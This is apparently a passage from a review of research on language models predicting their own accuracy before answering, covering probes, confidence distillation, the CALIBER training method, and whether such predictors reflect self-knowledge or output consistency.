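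The method worked less well on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Last-layer AUROC was 0.396 for Phi and 0.433 for Llama, so these models tended to favour "Yes" more on questions they got wrong. Chen and colleagues used 100 validation questions to find earlier layers with a more useful signal, which raised the AUROC to 0.564 for Phi and 0.632 for Llama. The best layer depends on the kind of question, so a developer may still need some graded examples.

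Methods that examine a finished answer generally did better than Internal Confidence. With Qwen, the best of them scored 0.781 on TriviaQA and 0.715 on SciQ, compared with 0.719 and 0.626 for Internal Confidence. The scores were closer on GSM8K, at 0.685 and 0.668. Internal Confidence took 0.2 or 0.3 seconds per question, while the other methods took between 2.5 seconds and three minutes. It could therefore be useful for deciding whether to look something up before answering, even though it can't use information from the answer itself.

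### Learning from confidence after the answer

In Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation*, the models' stated confidence was usually a little better after answering than before. Kale also trained probes on the hidden states of the five open models. Before the answer, the best probes had higher AUROCs than stated confidence on the same test questions, by 0.11 on factual questions, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. Their ECE was about 0.2 lower on factual questions and logic, but only 0.01 lower on mathematics.

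Kale then tried to transfer some of the advantage of answering first to a predictor that runs before the answer:

1. The model answers a set of training questions, and a "teacher" probe learns to predict the grades from its hidden states after each answer.
2. The teacher gives each training question a probability, such as 0.83.
3. A second predictor learns to reproduce that probability from the hidden states recorded before the model answered.

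Once training is finished, only the second predictor is needed, so the model doesn't have to answer first. Kale calls this future confidence distillation. Averaged over the five models, the AUROCs were:

| Questions | Probe before answering | Distilled predictor | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

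On factual questions, distillation also lowered ECE from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the probe after answering. Based on these averages, distillation closed 58% of the AUROC gap on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, which don't follow from the averages but might come from calculating a percentage for each model before averaging.

The distilled predictor uses only what the model had computed before answering, so its advantage must come from extracting more from the same hidden states, not from the answer itself. This is possibly because the teacher's probabilities are less noisy than grades. If the model guesses "tungsten" and happens to be right, the grade is 1, but the teacher might give the answer a probability of only 0.4.

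Some of the gain may also come from the type of regression. Kale used logistic regression for the ordinary probes and ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, for the distilled predictor. In a smaller comparison on factual questions, the ordinary probe had an ECE of 0.156 and the distilled predictor had an ECE of 0.121. When Kale used logistic regression for distillation too, ECE rose to 0.183, worse than the ordinary probe.

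Kale calls the method sample-efficient because it beats an ordinary probe even with 25 training examples. But the teacher had already learned from the full training split of roughly 1,000 graded questions, while the ordinary probe had only 25. The comparison therefore doesn't show that 25 graded questions in total would be enough.

The distilled predictors transferred only partly to new datasets. With 500 training examples, their average ECE was 0.19 on the kind of dataset they were trained on and 0.27 on a different dataset in the same domain. Ordinary probes had 0.23 and 0.31. Distillation therefore lowered ECE by about 0.04 in both cases, while changing the dataset raised it by about 0.08. Kale found no consistent benefit in transfer between domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

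Only CommonsenseQA uses multiple-choice questions, and its options were probably visible, so these results don't show how well a probe would work on multiple-choice questions without their options. They do show that a probe can find some information that stated confidence leaves out.

### Training the model to state a better number

A probe requires access to hidden states, which users of commercial models don't have. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) instead trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to write better confidence estimates. In each response, the model writes a confidence estimate, then its reasoning, its answer and a second estimate.

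The two estimates have different targets. During training, the model responds to each question 32 times. The target for the first estimate is the share of those responses that are correct, so if 20 are correct, the target is 0.625 for all 32. The target for the second estimate is 1 if that particular response is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model gets a higher reward the closer each estimate is to its target, and it also gets rewards for correct answers and for following the format.

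Both models were trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues then tested them on similar problems and on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Only the GPQA prompts included answer options, so on those questions the model had seen the options before it made even its first estimate.

Most of the reported improvements are in the second estimate, which the model gives after reasoning and answering. On mathematics, this estimate had an ECE of 0.028 for the smaller model, compared with 0.059 for the best competing method. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.025 for the larger model. These are good results, but they don't measure advance confidence.

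For the first estimate, Finlay and colleagues report only average confidence on right and wrong answers. Combining these with the models' accuracy gives the overall averages in the table:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Average first estimate | On right answers | On wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 78% | 75% | 78.5% | 62.6% |
| | GPQA | 38% | 52% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| | TriviaQA | 63% | 59% | 64.1% | 51.4% |
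| | SimpleQA | 5% | 37% | 42.9% | 37.2% |
| 30B | Mathematics | 82% | 93% | 93.6% | 91.2% |
| | GPQA | 58% | 89% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| | TriviaQA | 57% | 89% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| | SimpleQA | 5% | 88% | 87.8% | 87.6% |

On mathematics and TriviaQA, the smaller model's advance confidence was close to its accuracy and noticeably higher on questions it got right. On GPQA, its advance confidence differed by less than 2 points between questions it got right and those it got wrong, even though the options were visible. The larger model's advance confidence was roughly 90% almost regardless of the question, even on SimpleQA, where it got only 5% right. After it answered, its average confidence on GPQA was 65% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones.

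The training method may be part of the problem. It compares rewards across 32 responses to the same question. The first estimate has the same target in all of them, so if the model states nearly the same number each time, the rewards barely differ and it has little to learn from. Finlay and colleagues found that the estimates collapsed to a few values early in training. They therefore began by rewarding only the first estimate and the format, for 400 of the 500 training steps with the smaller model but only 100 with the larger one. The shorter initial phase might help explain the larger model's poor advance confidence.

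CoCA-lite, Finlay and colleagues' simplified version of an earlier method, trains only the confidence before reasoning. For the smaller model, its AUROC was 0.681 on mathematics, 0.606 on TriviaQA and 0.553 on GPQA. On mathematics, the larger model learned to state roughly its overall accuracy every time, which gave it an ECE of only 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. Finlay and colleagues describe the warm-up only for CALIBER, so CoCA-lite may have suffered the same collapse. Its failure doesn't prove that the larger model had no useful information to report.

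They also swapped the targets of the two estimates. This raised ECE on all three unfamiliar sets for both models, but they again scored only the estimate made after the answer. The swap should make little difference to the ideal first estimate, because under squared error the best estimate is the model's true chance of success whether the target is a single grade or a group average.

### What does a trained predictor learn?

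To look more closely at what training teaches, Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and generated arithmetic problems. The models saw the options both when predicting and when answering. They answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. The training target was the probability the model gave to the correct option.

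Besides fitting a probe, the researchers adjusted each model by training a small set of added weights. They held out whole topics for testing, including history and philosophy from MMLU-Pro and ophthalmology from MedMCQA. On these topics, the confidence models stated before training had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the trained predictor.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of training. The researchers gave every model plain text without the chat format most of them were trained on, and read only the first five tokens of the reply. Kale's open models received their usual chat format, and their stated advance confidence had AUROCs somewhat above chance. In addition, the 0.73 comes from a probe, so the trained models still hadn't learned to state their confidence.

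Yax and colleagues then asked whether the predictor had learned about accuracy or about output consistency, meaning how strongly the model favors one option. They define consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to tantalum and 1% to each of three other options, including tungsten, the correct answer. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is only 0.01. If it gave the 97% to tungsten instead, its consistency would be the same and its accuracy would be 0.97.

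On unfamiliar topics, the predictors mostly tracked consistency. For Qwen3.5 9B on MedMCQA, the predictor's estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted less than 25%, the chance level, even though the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

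On arithmetic, the same model's predictor instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the held-out questions were easy multiplications, and the training set included easy additions and harder multiplications, so the topic was barely new. Predictors trained on arithmetic and tested on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA also tracked consistency more than accuracy.

Yax and colleagues call these two forms of metacognition first-person and third-person. A first-person predictor uses how settled the model is on an answer, a signal available for any subject. A third-person predictor learns from past results which kinds of question the model gets right, as an outside observer could. The first-person form appeared early in training and transferred to new subjects, while the third-person form appeared later and worked only on questions similar to the training examples.

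A trained predictor can detect uncertainty on an unfamiliar topic but will probably miss a firm misconception. Training may add little when the options are visible, because a developer who can read their probabilities can calculate consistency without a trained predictor.

### What changes without the options

Because the models in this experiment saw the options and could answer with one letter, they may have worked out their answers inline, without writing anything, while processing the request for confidence. The probe could already detect consistency halfway through the layers, so it wasn't relying only on the final letter probabilities.

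Without the options, a model has no letters to choose between, but it might still be unsure between "tungsten" and "tantalum". A probe might detect that uncertainty, but the model wouldn't necessarily be as uncertain once it has the options. Yax and colleagues didn't test whether a predictor that sees only the stem would transfer to new topics as well as theirs did.

An advantage of training on stems over prompting is that a developer could settle whether the confidence refers to accuracy with or without the options by choosing which grades to train on. A predictor trained on stems and multiple-choice grades could also learn how much the options tend to help with each kind of question.

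### Knowledge of topics or knowledge of itself?

A predictor might succeed only by detecting which questions are hard. Testing it on subjects left out of its training makes it less useful to learn which subjects a model is good at, but the predictor could still rely on signs of difficulty that apply to any subject, such as obscure names or long calculations.

Xiao and colleagues used a good control, in which a second model learned to predict the first model's results and did so almost as well as the first model. None of the four studies above included this control.

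Tracking consistency could still involve some self-knowledge, because consistency reflects how settled a particular model is on an answer. But models may be inconsistent on the same questions, in which case one model could predict another's consistency too. Yax and colleagues could check this by training one of their ten models to predict another's accuracy and testing it on the same held-out topics. If models predicted their own accuracy clearly better than other models did, that would be much stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the rise in correlation from 0.04 to 0.73.
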